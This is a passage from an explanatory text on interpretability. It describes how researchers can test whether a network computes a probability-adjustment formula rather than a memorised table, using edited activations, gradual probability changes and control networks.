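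A single edited activation now has to produce the right answer to every question, which is a much stronger requirement than the theorem's assumption that each answer is separately reachable somehow. If only the answer about forcing the gauge changed correctly, the network might use the adjustment formula for that question but keep a separate copy of the coin's probability for the others.

**Researchers can change the probability gradually.** With this lamp, the formula's answer is 0.4 plus half the probability of heads, so raising that probability by 0.1 should raise the answer by 0.05, whatever the starting probability. If they also carry over the lamp from the other description, the same change should raise the answer by 0.04. A table with limited entries would jump from one stored answer to the next. The edited activations should stay within the range that real prompts produce.

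Researchers can check the result by running the same search on networks that can't be using the formula, such as an untrained copy of the model or a network deliberately trained to memorise answers. If the map scores just as well on these, even a high score on the real model is no evidence for the formula.

A network could pass all these tests and still use a table for part of the work. It might look up 0.7 × 0.9 in a memorised multiplication table, as many people do with 7 × 9. That would not count against it, because the adjustment formula specifies which probabilities to multiply and add, but not how to do the arithmetic.
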